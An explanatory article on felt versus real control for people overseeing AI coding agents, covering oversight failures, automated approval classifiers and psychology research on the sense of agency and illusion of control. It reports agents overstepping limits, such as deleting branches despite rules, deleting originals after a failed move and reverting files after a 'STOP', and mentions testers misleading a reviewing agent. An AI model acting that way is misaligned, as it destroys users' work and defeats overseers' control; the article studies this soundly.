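# Do people overseeing AI agents feel more in control than they are?

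## What felt control and real control mean when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its products, also defines agents mainly by their use of tools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires that an agent plan its own steps, which excludes software that only completes a line of code. An agent's overseer is the person who approves, watches, interrupts or reviews its actions. Overseers have some amount of control over the agent and a sense of how much they have. The two can differ, and few studies measure both in the same people.

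In an invented but ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to delete unused files from a project and fix a failing test. The agent asks permission before each command, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did by default when the company wrote *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. She approves a command that lists old files, then four more commands, the last of which deletes a folder. While the agent edits the test, she half-watches the text scroll past, with the stop key in reach. Ten minutes later, the agent reports that all tests pass, and she skims the changed lines and accepts them. A week later, a colleague finds that the deleted folder held the settings for the monthly billing run, which no test covers.

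The developer did three jobs in that session. She approved single actions before they ran, watched the run and could interrupt it, and reviewed the finished work. Overseers divide their effort unevenly among these jobs. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked mostly about review and rarely watched an agent live. They also wrote rules for the agent and drafted plans with it before it started. How many problems overseers have to catch later depends on that preparation.

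### Felt control and its neighbours

Felt control is how much control the overseer experiences or reports having. Psychologists study it as the sense of agency, the experience of causing events through one's own actions. They divide it into an immediate feeling of agency and a considered judgement, formed afterwards, that one caused the outcome. Researchers measure the judgement with questionnaires and the feeling with indirect measures such as intentional binding, a perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect. The feeling and the judgement can differ when someone gives an order instead of acting. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people who instructed a computer lacked the immediate feeling, and warns designers who want users to take responsibility against relying on that feeling.

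Researchers studying AI agents often measure something close to felt control, most commonly trust, and then discuss control. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send email. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, they rated its success at 3.70 on average, their trust at 3.10 and their wish that the agent ask before acting at 4.65. When it checked which file to hand in as coursework, the same ratings were 4.80, 3.80 and 2.40. So users can consider a result fairly successful and still strongly wish the agent had asked first. But that wish doesn't show how much control the students felt they had, and none of the seven ratings directly measured felt or real control.

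*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a questionnaire to measure perceived control directly, with separate items on trust, such as whether the agent is dependable or deceptive. The control items cover who can access the user's personal information and how the agent uses it. A user could score high on all of them and still feel helpless about which commands the agent runs. A score for felt control therefore means little unless the reader knows what the user feels in control of.

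An observer also cannot work out felt control by counting who did what. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), on artists who work with AI, makes this point about felt agency and so measures it by asking people directly. It also measures control separately from ownership, the feeling that a work is one's own.

Responsibility is the hardest related concept to separate from control, because it partly depends on control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system whose failure ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that someone who deploys an agent must answer for harm within the scope of their role even if they made no mistake and had no control over the particular action.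 They base this duty on the deployer's earlier chance to take precautions. An overseer who accepts this could correctly report full responsibility and almost no control.

### Real control as a difference in what happens

Real control is how much the overseer's presence changes what happens, compared with the same agent running without them. Where the concern is harm, one can write it as

real control = 1 − (harm with the overseer ÷ harm without the overseer)

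Suppose an agent damages 50 projects in 1,000 unsupervised runs and 35 in 1,000 supervised ones. Real control is then 1 − 35/50, or 0.3. It is 1 if the overseer prevents all harm, 0 if the overseer makes no difference, and negative if the overseer makes things worse, for example by refusing a security fix.

The formula fits the view of Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, though they grant that one could choose other purposes. An overseer who refuses every request scores a perfect 1, so a second measure is needed to record how much good work the overseer blocked. "Without the overseer" also needs a definition. If the developer wrote protective rules last month and they stay in force in both conditions, her score won't reflect the risk they reduce.

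To prevent a harm, an overseer has to notice the faulty action, judge it correctly and act in time, and the system then has to obey. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes real cases in which at least one of these steps failed. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public problem reports about three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The reports show what people relied on and what the software did, so they are mainly evidence about real control. Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, and the counts don't measure how common such failures are.

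No one in the 30 episodes reported noticing the problem before the action began. The person noticed it during the action in nine episodes, after the action but before further effects in five, and only after damage had occurred in 16. The lack of earlier detection is less surprising given that Yan included only episodes with real consequences, which excludes cases where a developer spotted a bad command and refused it.

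Noticing something does not help much if the overseer then misjudges it. In one Codex case, a component reported an error although another had already completed the change. The message prompted a retry that duplicated the work. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used shortcuts to judge what the agent had done, such as assuming it had followed its plan.

Control can fail because of timing. One Claude Code user had safety rules that loaded only when the agent opened files through a particular tool. The agent edited a file another way, without loading the rules, and corrupted it. The user noticed days later, after the corruption had spread to the backups, so restoring from them brought it back. A permission request can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats a request made after an irreversible step as notification rather than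 control.

The last link failed for a Gemini CLI user who had written rules that forbade the deletion of branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. Another user typed "STOP" while an agent was making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command that reverted files, without checking for unsaved work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for means of influence that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

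Their list of conditions for effective oversight overlaps with the four links. The overseer needs causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the capacity to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. Knowledge covers noticing and judging, self-control affects whether the overseer acts in time, and the system's obedience gives the overseer causal power. The chain has no link for fitting intentions because it is built on the assumption that the overseer wants to prevent the harm. That assumption may not fully hold for a developer who is late for a deadline.

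Because every link must hold, their rates multiply. Let an overseer notice 80% of faulty actions, judge 80% of those correctly and act in time on 80% of what remains, and let the system obey 80% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

About 59 of 100 equally harmful faults get through. Perfecting one link raises the product from 0.41 to only 0.51. The product can never exceed its weakest factor, so an overseer who notices one fault in ten has a product of at most 0.1, however good the stop button is. The product equals real control only if all faults do equal harm and stepping in does none. Each rate counts only the cases in which the earlier links succeeded, and estimating the rates requires tests with known faults.

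Overseers see some of these links much better than others. A developer who refuses a command and sees that it does not run knows immediately that her refusal worked, but when she misses a fault, nothing shows her that she missed it. Felt control might therefore depend on the link that is easiest to see, though this is a conjecture that the interviews and incident reports above cannot test.

### When the two match and when they do not

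Felt and real control can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | High real control | Low real control |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt control** | The overseer stops most faults and knows it | The overseer feels in charge while most faults pass |
| **Low felt control** | The overseer could stop most faults but doubts it | The overseer can change little and knows it |

An overseer's sense of control is calibrated when it matches the control they actually have, and that includes the bottom right cell. Calibration there doesn't make the agent safer, but it can keep the overseer from making things worse. One Codex user in Yan's collection restarted the program and found that the latest conversation had vanished, leaving an old checkpoint with a button marked "Continue". The user did not press it, because replaying the old step might have repeated work with real effects. The Gemini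 CLI user with the 14 rules belongs in the top right cell, at least until the first branch disappeared, and had good reason to feel more in control than they were.

An overseer who wrongly believes that an agent's dangerous commands are under control has little reason to check again, so faults go unnoticed. Pleasant interaction may add to this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, based on studies of AI systems that flatter their users, that exchanges people find helpful can still weaken the scepticism oversight needs. People other than the overseer can also get a false impression of control. Baum and colleagues want overseers to set an agent's rules in advance and inspect its records afterwards, but they concede that such documents can end up satisfying a regulator without changing anything.

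Feeling too little control also causes problems. An overseer who doubts that a stop would work in time may step in early and often, and lose the benefit of using an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turns its user into something more like its maintainer. An overseer with the same doubt may instead stop watching. In the survey for the same study, 25.2% of respondents reported that their attention to the agent was limited or had declined. Low felt control is only one possible cause, along with time pressure and growing trust.

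### Control over the decision, the action and the outcome

It also matters what the overseer controls, which may be the decision (what the agent is to do), the action (what it actually executes) or the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). Control over one does not guarantee control over the next. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, one student made the decision to send an email but did not control the moment of sending. The student admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought the agent should have held it back for review.

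In one of Yan's cases, the agent's action departed from the user's decision with worse results. Claude Code was supposed to move some folders, but the move failed and the agent deleted the originals, so the user lost five project directories. The user who typed "STOP" had some control over the action, because the edits did end, but still didn't control the outcome.

A person can control every decision an AI agent makes and still have no control over the outcome. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and turns down low-priority meetings. Its refusals gradually cut a student off from supervision. If the agent had asked about each refusal, the leader might well have approved them all, since the harm lies in the pattern. The leader could then truthfully report a great deal of control over decisions, but a researcher who took that as a report about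 outcomes would overstate the leader's control.

### Longer runs and fewer prompts

Agents now work for longer stretches before anyone steps in. Anthropic found that most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person cannot easily approve each step of a turn that long.

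Vendors have begun to shift approval from users to automated systems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a second agent decides whether to allow actions that would reach outside the sandbox, the walled-off space where the first agent may work freely. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. With the second agent, three actions reached the user. They warn that testers have misled the reviewing agent and that it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Claude Code has a similar mode, which became the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change partly by habit, since users were approving 97% of prompts. An automatic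 classifier checks the agent's actions, and the user gets the prompts back if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

Such checks change the baseline for real control, because the agent "without the overseer" now includes a classifier. Suppose an overseer working alone stops 41 of 100 equally harmful faults. If a classifier is added that stops 90, and the overseer catches one of the remaining ten, nine faults get through instead of 59. The system is much safer, but the overseer's real control has dropped from 0.41 to 0.1. Whether felt control also drops is an open question, and neither company's account of its automatic checks includes a measure of how much control users feel.

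## How the sense of agency arises and how it is measured

Overseers may or may not feel less in control once a classifier approves most of an agent's actions, depending on what produces the feeling of control. One explanation is based on how the brain controls movement, and another on how people infer causes. Experiments on both explanations measure how much control participants feel, usually in tasks where the researchers already know what each participant causes.

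### Matching a prediction to a result

According to the comparator account, the sense of agency is a by-product of motor control. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi et al., 2025) illustrates this with someone who wants to turn on a light. The brain computes a command for the hand from this intention and sends a copy to an internal model, which predicts what the person is about to see and feel. When the hand presses the switch, the brain compares the prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. The person feels that they turned on the light if it comes on as predicted, but this feeling weakens if nothing happens or the light is the wrong colour.

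The brain needs such predictions anyway, because a motor system that only waited for feedback would be slow to correct its errors, as *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains. The account also fits an observation in *From action intentions to action effects*, that people rarely have a vivid experience of agency but clearly notice when an action doesn't unfold as expected. But when the comparison finds no mismatch, it produces no error signal, and it isn't obvious why the absence of a signal should feel like control. *The feeling of agency hypothesis* questions the evidence that this mechanism produces any distinctive feeling.

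The account is also hard to apply to AI agents because of a mismatch described in *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grunbaum, 2018). The comparator predicts sensations from the limbs and eyes, whereas the standard experiments study control over outside events. A developer's brain may predict exactly how the mouse button will feel under her finger, but it is much less clear that the same mechanism predicts which files the agent will delete.

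Schreiner and colleagues tested whether felt control depends on motor predictions. In each of two experiments, 16 people moved a pen on a graphics tablet, with their arms under a cover, to send an invisible cursor into a target area. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was false on some trials. Under the comparator account, someone who aimed badly should feel little control when the target turns green, because they would have predicted a miss from their movement. But participants' ratings of control followed the colour. In the first experiment, the Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data, favoured the colour by more than 10^116 to one.

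The false green signals followed narrow misses, which people may not sense when they cannot see their arms. But the pattern held in the second experiment, which included larger errors. If the pattern carries over to AI agents, a green test result could make an overseer feel more in control whether or not her decisions contributed to that result.

### Inferring a cause from a thought

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) proposed that people feel they have willed an act when they infer that their own thought caused it. The thought must come shortly before the event (priority) and fit it (consistency), and there must be no other apparent cause (exclusivity). They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. The branch moves, and later this happens again. Most people would start to feel that they were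 moving the branch. They wouldn't if the branch moved before they thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if they saw a lumberjack pushing the branch.

It is uncertain how long before the event the thought can come, but Wegner and Wheatley suggest a limit between three and 30 seconds, based on how long a thought stays in mind without rehearsal. Even a detailed plan adds little to the feeling of authorship unless the person recalls it as the act occurs. A developer who gave an agent its task ten minutes ago may therefore feel little authorship of the edit it is making now, although her request caused it.

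One experiment tested how timing affects the sense of agency in 51 students. Each student sat opposite a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. With their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse, the two moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects, stopping every 30 seconds or so. The student heard music and occasional words, such as "swan", through headphones. On four trials, the partner followed hidden instructions and forced the cursor to stop on the object named in the student's headphones. The word came 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. The student then marked a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop".

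On average, the students rated the forced stops as 52% intended, close to the 56% for stops the partner left to them. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. Hearing an object named did not bring the students' free stops any closer to it, so they probably had not helped the partner reach the named objects on the forced stops.

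The data are limited, however, because the partner often couldn't force a stop cleanly. That left between 27 and 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. The students also kept their fingers on the board throughout, so some may have been rating a joint movement, and they couldn't use the scale to mark a stop as entirely the partner's.

*Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) removed most of that ambiguity. Each participant stood before a mirror with both arms hidden under a smock, while a helper behind them reached forward through its sleeves. The helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as to wave with the right hand. The 16 participants who also heard the instructions rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the 17 who heard nothing rated it at 2.05. In a later experiment, hearing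 the instructions three seconds after the helper did made no difference to participants' ratings, which supports the priority condition.

Knowing what was coming thus raised felt control where real control was zero, but only to 3.00, which is below the middle of the scale. The ratings don't support the claim by Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, that people in this task experienced high degrees of agency. The basic effect does seem to be general, since *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* cites many later studies that found it with other actions, such as stopping a moving square on a screen.

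People can also underestimate their own control when they see another possible cause. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments by Wegner and Fuller in which students pressed keys to answer easy questions on behalf of a partner whose fingers lay on top of theirs. Although the partner heard no questions, the students answered 87% correctly and credited the partner with 37% of the influence. An overseer whose own instructions determined a result might likewise give the agent too much credit.

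### Weighing both kinds of cue

Synofzik and colleagues think each account goes wrong by ignoring the difference between the feeling and the judgement of agency. The feeling needs no concepts, while the judgement also draws on context and background knowledge. A comparator might explain much of the feeling, but it can't explain how someone who notices they are alone in a room concludes that they must have made a noise. Inference can explain that conclusion, but it comes too late to pick out, from moment to moment, the sensations caused by one's own movements. Even crickets can do that, presumably without forming beliefs about it.

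They propose that the brain uses both kinds of cue and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. In the theory of perception from which they take the idea, a cue's weight is proportional to its precision, the inverse of its variance. For a movement cue with variance *m* and an outside cue with variance *e*,

weight of the movement cue = (1/*m*) ÷ (1/*m* + 1/*e*)

If we use invented values of 1 for *m* and 4 for *e*, the movement cue gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. If the movement cue gets noisier and *m* rises to 16, its weight falls to 0.0625 ÷ 0.3125, or 0.2, and the outside cue dominates. Synofzik and colleagues give no values, and it is hard to say what unit would put a muscle signal and a belief on the same scale.

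*Sense of agency in health and disease* argues that internal cues normally outweigh external ones, partly based on brain operations on seven patients. When surgeons stimulated one region strongly enough, patients reported movements they had not made, and when they stimulated another, patients moved without reporting it. External cues matter more when internal ones are missing. Synofzik and colleagues cite an experiment by Moore and colleagues in which sounds played beforehand affected people's perception of their movements most when the movements were passive. An overseer's only movement is usually a key press or a click, so external cues probably account for much of what she feels about the agent's work.

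### Steered choices that feel free

Stage magicians exploit such cues when they "force" a card, steering a spectator to one the magician chose in advance. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) summarises experiments on two forcing techniques. In the classic version, the magician handles the deck so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers at the moment of picking. This worked 45% of the time, and people reported as much freedom when they took the target card as when they took another. In the visual version, the magician riffles through the deck and shows the target card slightly longer than the rest. In that experiment, 98% of participants chose the target and still reported a free choice.

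Pailhès and Kuhn tested a trick in which the spectator makes a free choice that has no effect. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere. The magician lays one pile across the other, pauses, and points the spectator to the card that was on top of the deck before the cut. Two of 30 participants realised that their cut had made no difference. The group gave about the same ratings of control as 30 others who received the card they had cut to. In a later experiment, they numbered the backs of the cards so that anyone could track the target card, and still only five of 30 participants saw through the trick.

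Across both groups in the first experiment, the average rating of control was 46.8 out of 100. Even the people who got their own card had cut to it face down, so they couldn't have aimed for a particular one. This may partly explain why the two groups gave equal ratings. Still, 28 people did not notice that their action had changed nothing.

In *Forced Yet Free*, Toida (2026) distinguishes these tricks by the link they interfere with. The classic and visual versions bias a decision that still determines the outcome, while the crossed piles cut the link between a free decision and its outcome. Toida also cites an experiment on similar steering outside magic, in which an AI system led conversations towards preset targets while participants reported fairly high agency (Wen and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent could interfere with either link without intending to deceive. It biases the decision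 if it proposes one plausible command without mentioning the alternatives. It cuts the link between decision and outcome if it gets the same result another way after the overseer refuses.

### What a click on "approve" supplies

When an AI agent asks permission to run a command, clicking "approve" gives the user almost every kind of cue that contributes to a sense of agency, but most of these cues are weak.

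| Cue | What the click supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Movement matches prediction | The button responds as expected | A motor prediction of the command's effects |
| Thought comes first | The prompt brings the command to mind just before it runs | An idea that began with the overseer |
| Thought fits the event | The agent does what the prompt described | A full grasp of what the description implies |
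| No rival cause | The command waits for the click | Exclusivity, since the agent is plainly acting too |
| Result matches the goal | A success message may follow | Evidence that the approval contributed to the success |

The developer makes the same finger movement whether she approves a command that lists files or one that deletes them, so her motor signals don't indicate which will follow. She should feel strongly that she clicked, but have a much weaker immediate feeling that she deleted the files. That would agree with the finding that people who instruct a computer lack the immediate feeling of agency.

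Her considered judgement is harder to predict because it depends on how she sees the agent's role. She should attribute less of the result to herself if she sees the agent as a second actor, and so a rival cause, than if she sees it as a tool, like the light switch. Habit also matters, because an overseer who approves without reading has no prior thought that the event could match.

Overseers may also feel some control when they watch without clicking. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that spectators were more likely to think they had influenced a basketball shooter's success if they had thought positively about it beforehand. An overseer hoping for a test to pass is in a similar position. None of these experiments used approval prompts, so the table and the conclusions drawn from it are predictions.

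### Rating scales

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people to rate it, using either a published questionnaire such as the Sense of Agency Scale or items the researchers write themselves. Ratings need no equipment, work for events of any length, and can cover the decision, the action and the outcome separately. They mainly reflect the judgement of agency.

The main drawback is interruption, since a question after every command would change the overseer's job. A single question at the end, however, misses what happened along the way. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of most studies of technologies that extend human abilities.

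The wording of questions about control can make the answers hard to interpret. Some of Pailhès and Kuhn's participants explained their low ratings by saying that the experimenter had told them which card to take, or that they couldn't see its face, neither of which had anything to do with the trick. Schreiner and colleagues asked people how responsible they felt for the target's colour but gave them a slider labelled from no control to full control. This mixes responsibility with control, and the two can differ in an overseer. In the first mirror experiment by Wegner and colleagues, answers about control over the arms and about consciously willing them to move correlated at only 0.44.

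Ratings of control do carry some information. In Pailhès and Kuhn's version with numbered cards, participants who saw through the trick reported less control than those who did not. Asking overseers "How much control did you have over which files the agent deleted?" is better than asking "How much in control did you feel?"

### Intentional binding

Because people may answer such questions strategically or misread them, researchers have looked for ways to measure the sense of agency without mentioning control. The most widely used is intentional binding, in which people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

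In the clock method, named after the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, participants watch a hand move round a dial. They press a key whenever they like and hear a tone shortly afterwards. They then report where the hand was when they pressed or, in separate rounds, when they heard the tone. Researchers also run rounds with only a key press or only a tone, since people misjudge the timing of single events too. Suppose the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds, and one participant's average errors are these:

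| Event | Alone | When the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 10 ms too early | 15 ms too late | 25 ms later |
| Tone | 20 ms too late | 40 ms too early | 60 ms earlier |

Based on the errors for single events, the gap should seem to last 250 + 10 + 20 = 280 ms. When the press causes the tone, the gap seems to last 250 − 15 − 40 = 195 ms. Binding is the difference, 85 ms, which is also the sum of the two shifts.

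To attribute any of this 85 ms of binding to voluntary action, the researcher needs another condition in which a device pushes the participant's finger onto the key. If binding is still 60 ms in that condition, only the remaining 25 ms depends on the participant choosing to press.

Interval estimation is simpler. Participants judge how many milliseconds passed between the press and the tone. If the gap is really 400 ms, and someone estimates it at 310 ms when they press the key themselves and 370 ms when the device pushes their finger, the difference in binding is 60 ms. This method leaves the eyes free for another task, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone has shifted, and some people are poor at estimating time in milliseconds.

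Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, recommend binding to researchers who study interfaces because it measures the degree of agency, not just whether it is present. In one experiment they describe, binding was stronger when people caused a beep by tapping their own arm, which had a sensor on it, than when they pressed a key. A designer might not have found such a difference by asking people. But Limerick and colleagues warn that the measure may not suit interactions on much longer timescales. This would exclude much of the work done with AI agents, where a test run may finish several minutes after someone approves it.

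### Sensory attenuation and EEG

People also perceive sensations as weaker when they cause them themselves, an effect called sensory attenuation. Researchers take it as a sign that the brain predicted the sensation. In an experiment that Toida describes, people moved one hand while two robotic arms reproduced the movement as a touch on the palm of the other. The touch felt stronger the more its timing or direction differed from the movement. The method shows whether a prediction matched a sensation, and it needs a stimulus with controllable intensity and precise timing. It could be used to study the click or vibration of a stop button, but not the deletion of a folder, which produces no sensation whose strength a person could judge.

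Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can run continuously without asking people questions. Toida and colleagues used it to study people who heard delayed sounds from their own movements. One brain response appeared when the delay was near the limit of what people could consciously detect. A later response accompanied noticing the delay and a weaker feeling of having caused the sound. A single brain signal therefore can't capture every part of the sense of agency.

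Villa and colleagues reanalysed EEG recordings from a situation closer to work with AI. In it, 27 people played a card game twice, once on their own and once while falsely believing that an AI system was improving their thinking with inaudible sounds. Power in the alpha and low beta frequency bands was slightly lower when people believed they were playing unaided, which Villa and colleagues interpret as a stronger sense of agency.

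The recordings do not justify so much confidence. Villa and colleagues report no questionnaire items about how much control the players felt, so nothing in the data ties the brain signal to that experience. Winning instead of losing a card changed alpha power about ten times as much as the supposed AI help did. They also cite an earlier study that found the opposite pattern, with a stronger sense of agency accompanying more power in these bands. Until someone validates the signal against ratings of felt control in similar tasks, a difference in the signal between two conditions cannot establish a difference in felt control. An EEG study of overseers would also need 20 or 30 electrodes per person and extensive data cleaning.

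### What binding can and cannot show

The term "intentional binding" implies that intention produces the binding. Toida reviews several findings that challenge this. Buehner (2012) found that the time between a mechanical cause and its effect also seems shortened. Kirsch and colleagues (2019) and Kong and colleagues (2024) found that binding does not always differ between voluntary and passive movement. In passive movement, a device pushes the person's finger onto a key, but the key press still causes the tone. Synofzik and colleagues warned in 2013 that binding might reflect causality in general.

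Results on choice are also mixed. Barlas and Obhi (2013) reported stronger binding when people had more actions to choose from. Schwarz and colleagues (2019) found that choosing an action changed people's ratings of agency but did not change binding.

Some evidence supports continued use of the measure. In the original study by Haggard and colleagues (2002), the gap seemed shorter than it was after voluntary actions and longer than it was after involuntary ones. Anyone who attributes binding to causation alone has to explain this difference. Expectations also affect binding. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Moore and Haggard in which a tone usually followed a key press. Binding appeared even on trials without a tone, when the press had no effect. Ebert and Wegner (2010), whom Toida cites, found that a better fit between action and event raised both binding and self-reported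 authorship, although the two did not always change together. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* still treats binding as an indirect estimate of the feeling of agency.

A Bayesian model by Tanaka (2024), which Toida also discusses, can accommodate much of this. In the model, the brain estimates how likely the action and the outcome are to share a common cause. It combines that estimate with the observed time between them, the uncertainty of each signal and how quickly it expects an effect to follow. The more likely a common cause seems, the more the perceived times shift to fit a single causal sequence.

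A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the senses register a gap of 250 ms, while a causal effect would normally follow after 150 ms. If the two figures are equally reliable, the best estimate for causally linked events is their average, 200 ms. For unlinked events it stays at 250 ms. Someone who considers a link 80% likely and averages over both possibilities perceives

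0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 250 = 210 ms

which is 40 ms of binding. At 40% likely, the perceived gap is 230 ms and the binding only 20 ms. Intention can strengthen binding here by making the link seem more likely, but so can a visible mechanism. Voluntary and passive movement should produce equal binding when people are equally sure of the link and time both movements equally well. Toida adds that observers don't all follow one Bayesian strategy and that the model is not the only possible mechanism. It nevertheless explains the conflicting results better than the view that binding is a direct reading of agency.

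If that is right, binding measures how strongly a person perceives two events as cause and effect, and intention is one of several influences on it. Researchers can still use it to test parts of an interface that respond within a second. For example, they could compare trials in which the overseer presses "stop" with trials in which a device pushes the overseer's finger onto the button, with the agent halting and a tone sounding 300 ms after each press. Stronger binding in the voluntary trials would suggest that acting adds to the perceived link. If binding were equal, researchers couldn't tell whether the overseer felt any agency or simply saw that the button worked. The study would also need ratings, and neither measure would establish whether stopping the agent prevented any harm.

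The procedure could also disturb the oversight it is meant to study. It takes many repetitions, and an overseer watching a clock hand isn't reading the agent's commands, so she may catch fewer faults. Interval estimation interferes less. Neither method works when the effect arrives long after the click. Of these measures, only a rating applies to the developer who learned a week later that she had approved deleting the billing settings.

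## When people overestimate their influence on outcomes

People have an illusion of control when they believe that they influence an outcome more than they do. Researchers measure felt control through ratings, bets or prices, in tasks where they set the real control themselves, usually at zero. In some experiments, people make a choice in a game of chance, such as which lottery ticket to take. In others, they press a button many times and then judge how much it affected the outcome. Someone who approves an agent's actions one after another is more like the person pressing the button, and the results of the button experiments have also held up better.

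### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in a 1975 paper that reported six studies. In the best known, office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of 26 others a card that matched one a picker had taken. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let the workers name a price. Those who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, as Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Bar-Hillel and Neter report that ten of the pickers and five of the others at first refused to sell.

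In another of Langer's studies, participants did not choose their original lottery tickets. Some learned their three numbers over successive days, while others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that people confuse luck with skill when a game of chance has features of a game of skill: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

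But the price people ask for a ticket, or their refusal to swap it, doesn't show what they believe about their odds. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered them a small payment to exchange their ticket for another. Fewer than half accepted, while over 90% accepted the same offer for pens. The experiment's controls ruled out inflated beliefs about winning, and Bar-Hillel and Neter attribute the reluctance to the regret people would feel if the ticket they gave away won. The people in Langer's study who picked their own tickets may also have liked the player on the card.

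### Judging control over a light

The button experiments ask people directly how much control they have, after giving them a chance to find out. Researchers compare the answers with the contingency between action and outcome, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP is the probability of an outcome when a person acts minus its probability when they do not. If a light comes on 75% of the time when someone presses a button and 25% of the time when they don't, ΔP is 0.5. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, ΔP is zero and pressing the button has no effect.

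People are often good at judging how much they influence an outcome. According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, their judgements follow quite subtle changes in ΔP, and they tend to recognise when they have no control. They misjudge their control mainly under two conditions. The better documented condition is frequent good outcomes, whose effect Jenkins and Ward showed in 1965 and Alloy and Abramson in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes Alloy and Abramson's task, in which students decided on each trial whether to press a button to turn on a light. Pressing the button had no effect on whether the light came on. Afterwards, students without signs of depression systematically overestimated their control, while mildly depressed students judged it more accurately.

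*Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* describes a task in which people press one of two keys to try to make a happy face appear. Their choice of key has no effect, but they report having some control if the face appears 75% of the time and little or none if it appears 25% of the time. More recently, *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* found the same effect of frequency in two experiments with a light bulb, with 70 and 99 participants. Ratings of control rose as the bulb lit up more often, and in the larger experiment the frequency of the light accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings.

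The other condition is that people act often. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* explains that a useless remedy seems more effective the more often people use it, especially if most patients recover anyway. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients recover with or without a certain medicine. One doctor gives it to 80 patients and another gives it to 20. These invented numbers would produce the following counts:

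| | Doctor who treats 80 | Doctor who treats 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 64 | 16 |
| Treated, not recovered | 16 | 4 |
| Untreated, recovered | 16 | 64 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 4 | 16 |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 |

The medicine has no effect in either column, but the first doctor sees 64 patients recover after taking it and the second sees only 16. Anyone who gives extra weight to those coincidences will judge the medicine more effective in the first doctor's practice. This may also explain why Alloy and Abramson's groups differed, if mildly depressed students press the button less often and so see fewer coincidences.

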